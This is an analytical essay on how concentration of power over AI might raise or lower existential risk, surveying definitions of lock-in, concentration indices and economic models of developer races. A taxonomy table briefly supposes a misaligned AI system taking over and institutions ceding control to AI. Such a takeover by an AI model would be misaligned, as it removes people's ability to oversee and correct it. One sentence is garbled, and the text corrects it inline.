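# How concentration of power over AI raises and lowers existential risk

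## What concentration of power means and how it could relate to existential risk

Concentration of power over AI is the degree to which a few companies, governments or individuals control advanced AI systems and hold the influence that this control gives. Whether it makes the worst outcomes of AI more or less likely is an open question, and there are plausible intuitions on both sides.

Intuitively, concentrating power over AI could lower existential risk because three parties can agree to slow down, or keep a dangerous discovery secret, more easily than thirty can. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, accepts much of this in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*. It says that a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, that the risk of great power war would fall away if one country held all the power, and that catastrophic misuse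 of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had the means. But there is also an intuition that spreading power is safer, because rivals watch one another and can resist whichever of them turns dangerous. The profile cites the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and warns that rulers with an AI advantage could make their rule very hard to end. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, but finds it unclear whether it would make the other AI risks better or worse overall.

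The same tension arises in designing institutions. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which proposes a federalist scheme for governing AI, central bodies can prevent catastrophes, but too much centralisation creates a single point of failure. Both claims may well be right, since they concern different dangers and perhaps different amounts of concentration.

### Existential risk, lock-in and hazard

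Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Bostrom divides these risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismal and irreparable form. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it in good shape but later loses its prospects permanently. A lasting world dictatorship can therefore be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks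 further technological change as one route to permanent stagnation. A regime that embraced technology and used it cruelly would fit flawed realisation.

The definition of existential catastrophe remains unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveyed the possible definitions and asked, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. The choice matters for concentrated power. Suppose a dictator could give up power but almost certainly never will. He has arguably left humanity's potential intact while greatly reducing the expected value of the future, so his rule is an existential catastrophe if the definition is based on expected value, but perhaps not if it is based on potential.

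Lock-in is hard to define. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that if lock-in means a state that nobody can leave, the term excludes rulers who could change their minds but don't. If it means any state that persists, it may cover too much, or it may exclude a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is significantly less so afterwards. Forethought concedes that "notably" and "significantly" are imprecise. For most purposes, lock-in can be taken to mean an arrangement of power or values that has become practically irreversible.

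Lock-in can happen in stages. A world government that is secure for ten years may use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought notes that a balance among several powers could also be locked in if defence became and remained much easier than attack.

Catastrophes can arrive at different times, and modellers handle this with a hazard: the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, writes the rate as $\lambda(t)$. Over a short interval $dt$ the probability of catastrophe is about $\lambda(t)\,dt$. Over a whole period of length $T$, the cumulative hazard $H$ and the probability $P$ are

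$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

$H$ can exceed one and $P$ cannot. In the reference scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), $H$ is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. Doubling $H$ would raise the probability to about 94%. (The scenario rests partly on a judgement of risk, so nobody should read the 75% as a measurement.)

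Both models divide the hazard into state hazard, which accrues for every month that developers operate AI models of a given capability, and step hazard, which accrues for each unit of capability gained, however fast they gain it. If having fewer developers slowed progress, this would not by itself make progress safer, because it would add months of state hazard and leave the step hazard unchanged. Safety research would have to use the extra time to reduce both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* defines the catastrophe as loss of control, a state in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. Modeling the risk of a human dictatorship would require a separate hazard.

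A channel is one causal path from the distribution of power to existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone proposing a channel to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail, since concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. The same standard should apply to claims about dispersal, because the fact that many people hold a capability does not show that one of them will use it on a scale that nobody can contain.

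### What to count

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven concentration as a case in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower the majority in a way that becomes entrenched. This definition picks out the cases most worth fearing, but it includes only harmful cases, so it can't show whether concentration ever lowers risk. Answering that question requires quantities that an observer can measure before the outcome is known, and there are several.

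The simplest measure of concentration is the number of frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models of their day. In the debate over a single western project, for instance, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the change as going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

A bare count treats a giant and a straggler alike, so economists look at shares. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which explains how American antitrust agencies assess mergers, relies on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With each share $s_i$ written as a fraction, the index $C$ and its inverse, the effective number of actors, are

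$$C = \sum_i s_i^2, \qquad N = \frac{1}{C}.$$

If three developers have 50, 30 and 20% of the total, $C$ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 and $N$ is about 2.6. With equal shares, $N$ would be 3. The Department of Justice uses percentages instead of fractions, so a single firm scores 10,000 and 0.38 becomes 3,800. It calls a market highly concentrated when the score is above 1,800.

How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on which part of it is measured. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs the models. Those shares imply an effective number of about 1.4 for chip sellers and 1.2 for advanced manufacturers.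 For owners of compute, it could be anything up to nearly seven, depending on how evenly they split it.

The index also doesn't measure the lead, meaning how far the most advanced developer or state is ahead of its nearest rival in capability or time. Shares of 42%, 42% and 16% give the same 0.38 as before, even though the two largest developers are tied. A company with half of the world's compute may be only weeks ahead of its nearest rival.

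Power can also become more concentrated within a company or state, even if the number of companies and states stays the same. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them. Company leaders have similarly needed boards and executives. AI systems loyal to the leader could make these people dispensable.

The balance of power between states is also separate from how concentrated power is within each state. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government fears that China will overtake it and merges all American AI development into one "Project Fortress" under an oversight council. This leaves one American developer instead of several, but China remains a rival. One company holds three of the council's nine seats.

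The last aspect is public access, meaning how the AI that ordinary people and small firms can use compares with what developers keep for themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, and that access to the best models could become much narrower.

These quantities can easily move in opposite directions at the same time. Suppose the three developers above hold 50%, 30% and 20% of both frontier training and everyday AI use, and the two smaller ones merge. In the same year, somebody releases a good open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Thousands of independent operators come to account for 40% of AI use, and the two remaining developers split the rest equally.

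| Quantity | Before | After | Power becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | 3 | 2 | more concentrated |
| Effective number, by share of frontier training | 2.6 | 2.0 | more concentrated |
| Gap between the two largest shares of training | 20 points | 0 | more dispersed |
| Effective number, by share of AI use | 2.6 | about 5.6 | more dispersed |

Whether power concentrated that year depends on the danger one has in mind. The risk from bioweapons depends mainly on who can use the models, while the chances of a pact to slow down AI development depend on how many developers would have to sign it.

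### Whose power, and whether anyone sought it

These numbers don't show who the actors are. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes by a Forethought researcher, sorts the possibilities by whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and by whether somebody sought it or it accumulated without a plan. The examples below illustrate the four combinations.

| | Sought | Emergent |
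|---|---|---|
| Humans hold the power | Politicians carry out a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship | Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital until a few owners outweigh governments |
| AI systems hold the power | A misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, takes over | Institutions hand over one decision after another until human wishes stop counting |

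The notes treat both axes as spectra, and their author expects most real cases to involve some planning and some drift. She does not think it obvious that human concentration is better than AI concentration, or that emergent concentration is less bad than deliberate concentration. A reader objected to the second axis, arguing that any system that survives must seek power in some sense. The author admitted that the concept is messy but offered a practical test. If it helps to picture an actor consciously trying to concentrate power, the case belongs at the power-seeking end; if concentration happens without anyone planning it, the case belongs at the emergent end. Speed does not determine where a case falls. The politicians' plan takes ten years and is entirely deliberate, whereas rival firms might release superhumanly persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, and most people could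 lose their influence over events within months though no one intended it.

Her distinction between a concentration of power and a shift of power seems to me-free of that mess.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "Her distinction between a concentration of power and a shift of power is cleaner."]

After an AI takeover, many separate AI systems might hold power, with none of them dominant. The effective number of actors would then be very high, even though humanity would have no say.

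### How risk can change direction

The relation between concentration and risk is monotonic if each step towards fewer actors raises the risk, or if each step lowers it. It is flat if concentration doesn't affect the risk. A non-monotonic relation changes direction, as in a U shape, where the risk is lowest at an intermediate level of concentration, or an inverted U, where it is highest there. On an inverted U, a modest move away from either extreme raises the risk, even if the opposite extreme is just as safe as the starting point.

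As power becomes more concentrated, total risk can change direction even if the risk from each channel only rises or only falls. Let $c$ run from 0, where power is spread widely, to 1, where one actor holds it all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard from misuse is $0.4(1-c)^2$ and the hazard from dictatorship is $0.4c^2$. The hazards add, so the total is a U-shaped curve, with 0.4 at both ends and 0.2 in the middle. Two opposing channels do not always produce a U. If the hazards are linear, $0.4(1-c)$ and $0.4c$, the total stays at 0.4. If both curves bulge upwards, as with $0.4(1-c^2)$ and $0.4(2c-c^2)$, the total is 0.4 at the ends and 0.6 in the middle.

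Much depends on whether the first steps of concentration provide most of the safety and the last steps bring most of the tyranny. There is some reason to suspect that the last steps do bring most of the tyranny. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* lists the checks that now limit the powerful, including law, elections, access to information, and the wide distribution of money and military force, and observes that eroding one makes it much easier to erode the others. If so, the danger may grow slowly at first and then fast, though nobody has measured this relationship.

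The risk from a single channel can also rise and then fall as power concentrates. 80,000 Hours distinguishes a world in which power is already concentrated from the process of getting there, which could raise the stakes of competition and push powerful actors into risky bets for fear of losing out. If this fear is weak while nobody can hope to win everything, and gone once somebody has won, the risk from competition peaks in between.

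In each of the three numerical cases above, the value is 0.4 at both extremes, so comparing only a monopoly with a crowd would show no effect in any of them.

### The channels

Seven channels carry most of the argument on either side.

- The number of developers affects how hard they race and how much safety work each of them skips to keep up.
- The size of the lead affects whether the developer or state in front can afford to slow down when the danger is greatest.
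- The number of hands that hold a dangerous capability affects both the chance that somebody misuses it and the ability of everyone else to build defences.
- The balance of AI capability between great powers affects whether one of them goes to war to gain an advantage or to avoid losing one.
- Control over a large AI workforce or an automated army could let a small group seize a state without the soldiers and officials who might once have refused.
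- A world that depends on one AI system stakes everything on keeping control of that system, whereas a world with many has more chances of failure and perhaps more ways to contain one.
- The number of powerholders, the people with a real say in how the future's resources are used, affects how much of humanity's potential a surviving civilisation goes on to realise.

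## How the number of AI developers affects racing and safety

In most economic models of AI development, adding a developer makes the race more dangerous, because a developer that hurries keeps the full benefit of getting ahead but shares the danger it creates with everyone else. The effect of each extra rival varies between models, and in a few of them some extra competition makes the outcome safer. The results all describe what self-interested developers would do under stated assumptions, so it matters which assumptions lead to which results.

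### Skill and risk-taking

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a technical report that was published as a journal article in 2016. In the model, several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, $c - s$, wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

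Two parameters, $\mu$ and enmity ($e$), describe the kind of race. Each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Cutting corners can easily decide the race when $\mu$ is low, but when $\mu$ is high, differences in capability are much larger than anything a developer could gain that way. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, so at an enmity of 1 it regards losing as no better than a disaster. Real firms' enmity may be below 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first is not that great an advantage, or because the disaster would damage the wider economy.

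In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose all $N$ developers have chosen the same $s$, and one of them considers trimming it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth $se$, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. On the other side, its AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster by $\varepsilon$, but this matters only if it wins, which happens with probability $1/N$. The cost is therefore $\varepsilon/N$. Developers stop trimming when gain and cost are equal, which gives

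$$s = \frac{\mu}{eN}, \qquad P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{eN}$$

as long as $\mu$ is below $eN$. Above that, everyone takes full precautions. The number of developers enters through the cost. A developer with four equal rivals expects to lose four times out of five, and whenever it loses, its own carelessness has cost it nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each developer knows its own capability and where every developer's capability is public. Such knowledge tends to raise the danger. With an enmity of 1, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster, first for two developers and then for five.

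| What each developer knows | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 4$ | $\mu = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67%, 83% | 8%, 33% | 2.1%, 1.6% |
| Everybody's capability | 67%, 83% | 23%, 45% | 12%, 27% |

Five developers are more dangerous than two in almost every case. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own. In that case, only low-capability developers cut corners, and the more developers there are, the less likely a low-capability one is to win.

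This relief doesn't last as the field grows, because the threshold for "low" capability rises too. At an enmity of 1, a developer cuts corners if its capability is below $N$. Take $\mu = 8$. With two developers, the winner cuts corners only if both have a capability below 2, which has a probability of $(1/4)^2$, or one in sixteen. With four developers, all four must be below 4, and the probability is $(1/2)^4$, also one in sixteen. The average risk from a winner who cuts corners is $1/(N+1)$, so it falls from a third to a fifth, and the probability of disaster falls from 2.1% to about 1.3%. With eight developers, everyone is below the threshold, and the probability of disaster is 11%. A sole developer would have no rival and so no reason to cut corners. The risk in this example therefore rises with the first rival, falls slightly until there are four developers, and then rises again.

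The dip matters little, because adding developers reduces risk only in races that are already fairly safe. At an enmity of 1, five developers are safer than two only when $\mu$ is above about 7.3, by which point the probability of disaster is around 2.5%. At an enmity of 0.5, the crossover comes at a $\mu$ of about 3.8 and a probability of about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging developers to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

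The model simplifies a lot by assuming that every newcomer is as capable on average as the incumbents, that there is a single race with a single winner, and that safety always slows development. The assumption about newcomers matters most for questions of concentration, because breaking up a company doesn't create new engineers or chips. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from an even simpler two-player race, attributes that race's bleak result to unrealistic assumptions, and then relaxes them.

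### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The industry's total resources are fixed, regardless of how many firms share them. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the probability of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, splitting the industry into more firms shifts a larger share of total resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom once it arrives.

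Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Dziuda explained in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the firm that builds AGI gains 100 if doom is avoided, every firm loses 200 if it isn't, and the probability of doom is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 200 = -20$. A firm that stays out while another wins has an expected payoff of $-0.4 \times 200 = -80$. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave it at zero, but no firm can ensure that alone, and $-20$ is better than $-80$.

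A firm in that position should welcome a rule that stopped everybody. Bueno de Mesquita draws this conclusion in the UChicago Harris article, where he says that calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-minded. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of several other American AI firms soon supported him (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). The model predicts such statements in a crowded race. But sincere alarm or a wish to hold back competitors would produce the same statements, so they are weak evidence for any one account.

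The critical market size also matters for policies that restrict chips or other inputs. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical size, but can make it safer when the number is below, because each firm can then invest in safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a fragmented industry and increase it in a concentrated one. If a government capped chips and later encouraged mergers, the cap might end up increasing risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

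Adding a developer can make the race safer if the newcomer has different aims. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments. A government project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. These benefits depend on the project staying cautious, and one founded out of fear of China, like Project Fortress, might not.

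### What a month of delay is worth to a developer

Neither model shows how much difference a third or fourth developer would make in an industry like today's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts to estimate this by modeling a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It uses the hazard from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which has state and step components. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, a fixed share of its choosing to research, and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes every later stage less dangerous, so slowing down can help.

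Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as how much one more month of delay would lower the industry's cumulative hazard. If $V$ is 5% a month, an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.05. A developer has to decide whether that benefit justifies what it would lose by waiting.

Delay costs a developer money partly because it postpones everything the developer hopes to earn. Gan sets this loss, the discount rate $r$, at 0.25% a month. Delay also lowers the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize $\Pi$, which comes on top of an enterprise value $B$ that every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by $e^{\kappa}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity). With $\kappa$ at 0.075, a lead of a year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

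When all $N$ developers are level, each wins with probability $1/N$, and one month of delay reduces that probability by about $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. To express this loss as a fraction of what the developer stands to receive, multiply it by the prize and divide by the developer's expected payoff:

$$\frac{\Pi\,\kappa(N-1)/N^2}{\Pi/N + B} = \frac{\kappa(N-1)}{N}\cdot\frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}.$$

The benefit is smaller than $V$. In the main version of the model, each developer contributes one $N$th of the industry's hazard, so by slowing down on its own it lowers the hazard by only $V/N$. It accepts the delay if $V/N$ is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by $N$ gives the condition

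$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}.$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Its first term is impatience, multiplied by $N$ because the developer counts only one $N$th of the danger. The second term is the contest for the prize, which grows with the number of rivals to take it from. A rule that delayed all developers together would not change the odds or anyone's position, and the whole of $V$ would count, so the hurdle would be just $r$. A sole developer would face the same low hurdle.

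With $\Pi$ equal to three times $B$, the figures are as follows.

| Developers | $Nr$ (% a month) | Contest (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
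| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Most of the increase in the probability of catastrophe comes from the first rival. Going from one developer to two adds 47 percentage points, the third developer adds 22 and the fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, because four developers already put everything except their 5% for safety into research and can't race any harder. The figures in the table weaken the case for moderate consolidation, since merging five developers into three would be a large step towards concentrated power but would only lower the probability of catastrophe from 81% to 75%.

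Making the prize depend less on speed could reduce the risk more than removing a competitor. If each month of head start counted for half as much, three developers would face a probability of 49%, slightly less than the 53% for two developers under the original contest. If the prize didn't depend on speed at all, the probability for three developers would be 12%. In practice, the contest might weaken if customers could easily switch to a better model released later.

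Gan also calculates that if each developer still competed for the prize but counted the full hazard from its own research, the probability would fall from 75% to 33%. Ending the competition and making developers count the full hazard each have a large effect when done first and a smaller one when done second, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds much more strongly to the prize.

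### How far to trust the percentages

The 75% for three developers is an input to the model. Gan took it, the 18 months and the number three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and the discount rate, assumed that three racing developers would each spend half their computing power on research, and chose $\kappa$ to produce that result. The 53% and the 81% are the model's results when the number of developers changes from that starting point, so none of the three percentages is an estimate of the real probability.

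Other assumptions give smaller effects. If development at full speed carried a 25% probability of catastrophe, the gap in risk between a three-developer race and a common rule would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with $\kappa$ unchanged, three racing developers would use about 8% of their computing power for research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of $\kappa$ would make developers settle on using half their computing power for research.

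The most important assumption is probably that safety knowledge builds up during a delay. If it didn't, $V$ would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow development. Anyone who thinks safety research can make little progress before more capable systems exist has good reason to doubt the whole table.

### If every new developer adds its own danger

The main version of Gan's model has an odd feature. Since each developer contributes one $N$th of the hazard, a newcomer adds no danger by itself, and risk rises only because everyone races harder. This is useful for isolating the effect of competition, but a new laboratory training powerful systems is presumably one more place where something could go wrong. Gan therefore tries the alternative, in which each developer's hazard stays at one third of the original total for three, however many others there are. The hurdle becomes

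$$3r + 3\kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}.$$

The first term no longer changes with $N$, because each developer now counts the same fixed amount of its own danger. The contest term has two parts that change in opposite directions as $N$ grows. The factor $1 - 1/N$ is the chance that the prize goes to somebody else, so it measures how much there is to take from rivals, and it rises with $N$. The fraction $\Pi/(\Pi + NB)$, the share of the industry's value that depends on the contest, falls because each newcomer adds its own enterprise value while the prize stays the same size.

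When the prize is three times $B$, the contest term is 6.75% a month for two developers, 7.5% for three, 7.2% for four and 6.75% for five. The location of the peak depends on the size of the prize relative to $B$. If we treat $N$ as continuous, the peak is at $1 + \sqrt{1 + \Pi/B}$, so a prize worth eight times $B$ would move it to four developers.

Beyond the peak, each developer races less hard as the number of developers grows, but total risk continues to rise. Developers face the same hurdle whether there are two of them or five, so each spends the same share of its computing power on research and creates the same hazard. Five developers therefore create two and a half times the total hazard of two. Gan finds that total risk rises steadily from one developer to five in the calibrated version of the model, but notes that this numerical result may not hold for other values.

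The two versions correspond to different policies. If a government licensed a new company with its own data centres, it would add both a competitor and a source of accidents. If it broke up an existing company, the industry's total computing power would stay the same, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would apply better.

### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, the number of developers stops mattering if every developer publishes its findings about AI capabilities as soon as it makes them. A breakthrough by one then advances all of them equally, so none can get ahead, and each wins the prize with probability $1/N$ whatever it does. The contest therefore no longer affects the hurdle.

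Full publication shrinks the other term as well. A developer that contributes more research speeds up the whole industry by one $N$th of its extra effort and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion, so it can no longer speed itself up while leaving most of the danger to others. When it weighs the change in hazard against the change in timing, the two factors of $1/N$ cancel, leaving the condition $V = r$, the same as under a common rule, whether there are two developers or twenty. Full publication would lower the average research share to 0.06% of computing power, compared with 0.33% if the only change were that the prize stopped depending on speed.

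Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan mentions delays, research that developers keep private, and foreign rivals who read the findings. Even a short delay restores some of the reward for speed. With $\kappa$ at 0.075, a three-month lead would multiply a developer's odds against each rival by about 1.25. The model also leaves out people who might misuse the findings, a serious omission when they concern dangerous capabilities.

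Openness would also be hard to enforce. If all the others published, a developer would be strongly tempted to keep a good idea secret, since it alone would have a head start. Gan offers the result as a benchmark and doesn't claim that developers would stay open without enforcement. Inspecting how much computing power each developer uses for safety would not have the same effect as openness, since it wouldn't make any findings public.

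Partial sharing may still help, though more modestly, by reducing enmity between developers. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to do this, and lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of their model.

### When competition rewards safety

So far, this section has treated safety only as a cost to the developer. Competition looks better for safety if customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which competing firms build on an AI provider, and both the firms and the provider can invest in safety. Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than they would if everyone in the market coordinated to maximise profit or welfare. But it also reduces their profits, which limits how much they can afford to invest.

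The same analysis suggests an advantage to having few providers supply many firms. A provider's investment in safety makes every firm that depends on it safer, so the return on that investment grows with the number of firms. When the provider invests more, the firms invest somewhat less, but total investment does not fall.

How much a race to the top among AI developers would reduce existential risk depends on what customers can see and buy. A bank can choose the system that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, which rewards the supplier that fixed them. But the bank has little reason to pay for a lower risk of human extinction, because everyone else would benefit without paying. A race to the top is therefore plausible for faults that show up in ordinary use. It would reduce existential risk only where the work that prevents those faults also prevents the larger danger, as better methods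 for making a system follow instructions might.

Greater safety effort can also encourage developers to go faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, three racing developers increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would lower it to 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it could lower the risk without ending the race.

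### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also slow deployment, because a firm may prefer to see whether a rival's product is safe before releasing its own. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product now or later. The product might be unsafe, and releasing it reveals whether it is. A firm that waits can run tests that may detect an unsafe product, and can learn from its rival's experience if the two technologies are similar. A firm that releases early keeps more than half of the later market if its product proves safe.

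The reward for being first can produce a race that neither firm wants. Suppose that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, that there is a 25% chance they are unsafe, and that tests are perfect. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period for a firm with the whole market, and an unsafe one costs the firm 4. (These numbers only illustrate the formulas.) If both firms wait and test, each firm's expected profit is 0.375. If both release without waiting, it is 0.25. But if a firm that released early would keep 90% of the market, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release. If it would keep 80%, both waiting and both releasing early are stable outcomes, and both firms may release because each fears that the other will. If it would keep only 60%, both firms wait.

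The opposite problem arises when tests are weaker. Suppose tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe products, the probability that a product is unsafe is 28%, and a firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market. Together the firms would earn 0.32 if both released now and 0.23 if both waited. Yet each firm prefers to wait, whatever the other does. If its rival releases first, it learns from that release whether its own product is safe and can still take 40% of the market. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms would earn more by releasing sooner. But such a pause might be very welcome as a way to reduce existential risk.

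In this model, firms race when the technology is unlikely to be unsafe, hold back too much when the risk is higher, and would not release early, with or without competition, when it is higher still. A race is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar, because both products are then more likely to prove safe and compete later.

Waiting to learn from a rival helps only if firms can still apply the lesson afterwards. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that the harm then stops. This may be true of a serious accident from which the industry recovers, but not of extinction or a permanent loss of control.

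Their analysis of a single firm also shows that having no competitors doesn't guarantee caution. A monopolist bears only its legal liability, which may be much less than the harm to society, and receives only its profit, which is less than the total benefit. It releases too readily whenever the ratio of total harm to liability is greater than the ratio of total benefit to profit. If consumers gained three times as much as the firm, the second ratio would be 4, so a monopolist liable for a tenth of the harm, which makes the first ratio 10, would be too eager. For an existential catastrophe, the collectible liability is a tiny fraction of the harm. The 6% that a sole developer faces in Gan's model has a similar weakness, since that developer is protecting its own future earnings and places no value on anybody else's losses.

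### Whether shared danger restrains anyone

Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer is sometimes enough to make them slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far above the safe level, and both race if they are well beyond it. A greater hazard, faster progress on safety and more patient firms all favour pausing, but rapid progress on safety alone doesn't rule out a race.

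*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the risk of a shared catastrophe, however large, doesn't deter players from moving now. Each player faces that risk whether they move or wait, so it cancels out when they compare the two options. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that as existential risk rises, people become more impatient and invest less in reducing it.

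The two results seem to depend on whether a developer believes that its own haste adds to the danger. If it expects somebody else to build the same dangerous system at about the same time anyway, slowing down would lose it the prize without saving anyone. If its own work makes a catastrophe more likely, it has a reason to slow down. In the main version of Gan's model, that reason always exists but is weighted by $1/N$, so a developer with one rival counts half of the danger it creates and a developer with nine rivals counts a tenth.

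## How the leader's margin affects the chance of slowing down

A leading developer's margin over its nearest rival can change even if the number of developers stays the same. Racing is usually most dangerous when two rivals are nearly level, because neither can slow down without falling behind. A developer that is far ahead can slow down and still lead, but whether it would choose to is less certain and depends largely on how much it earns from each month of its lead.

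### Why near-equality is dangerous

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a simple formula for two developers who know each other's capability. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the same formula as a limiting case of a model in which two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each side's score is its capability minus its safety level, so gaining one unit of capability raises the score as much as abandoning every precaution.

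Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. If the laggard loses, it expects $(1-e)s$, where $e$ is its enmity. If it wins, it expects its own safety level. It will therefore cut its safety as far as $(1-e)s$ in order to win, but no further. The leader stays in front as long as its lead covers the difference between the two safety levels:

$$s - (1-e)s = es \le \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

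up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, disaster is certain when the two are level, has a probability of 50% when the lead is half a unit, and is impossible when the lead is a full unit. With an enmity of 0.5, half a unit is enough for complete safety.

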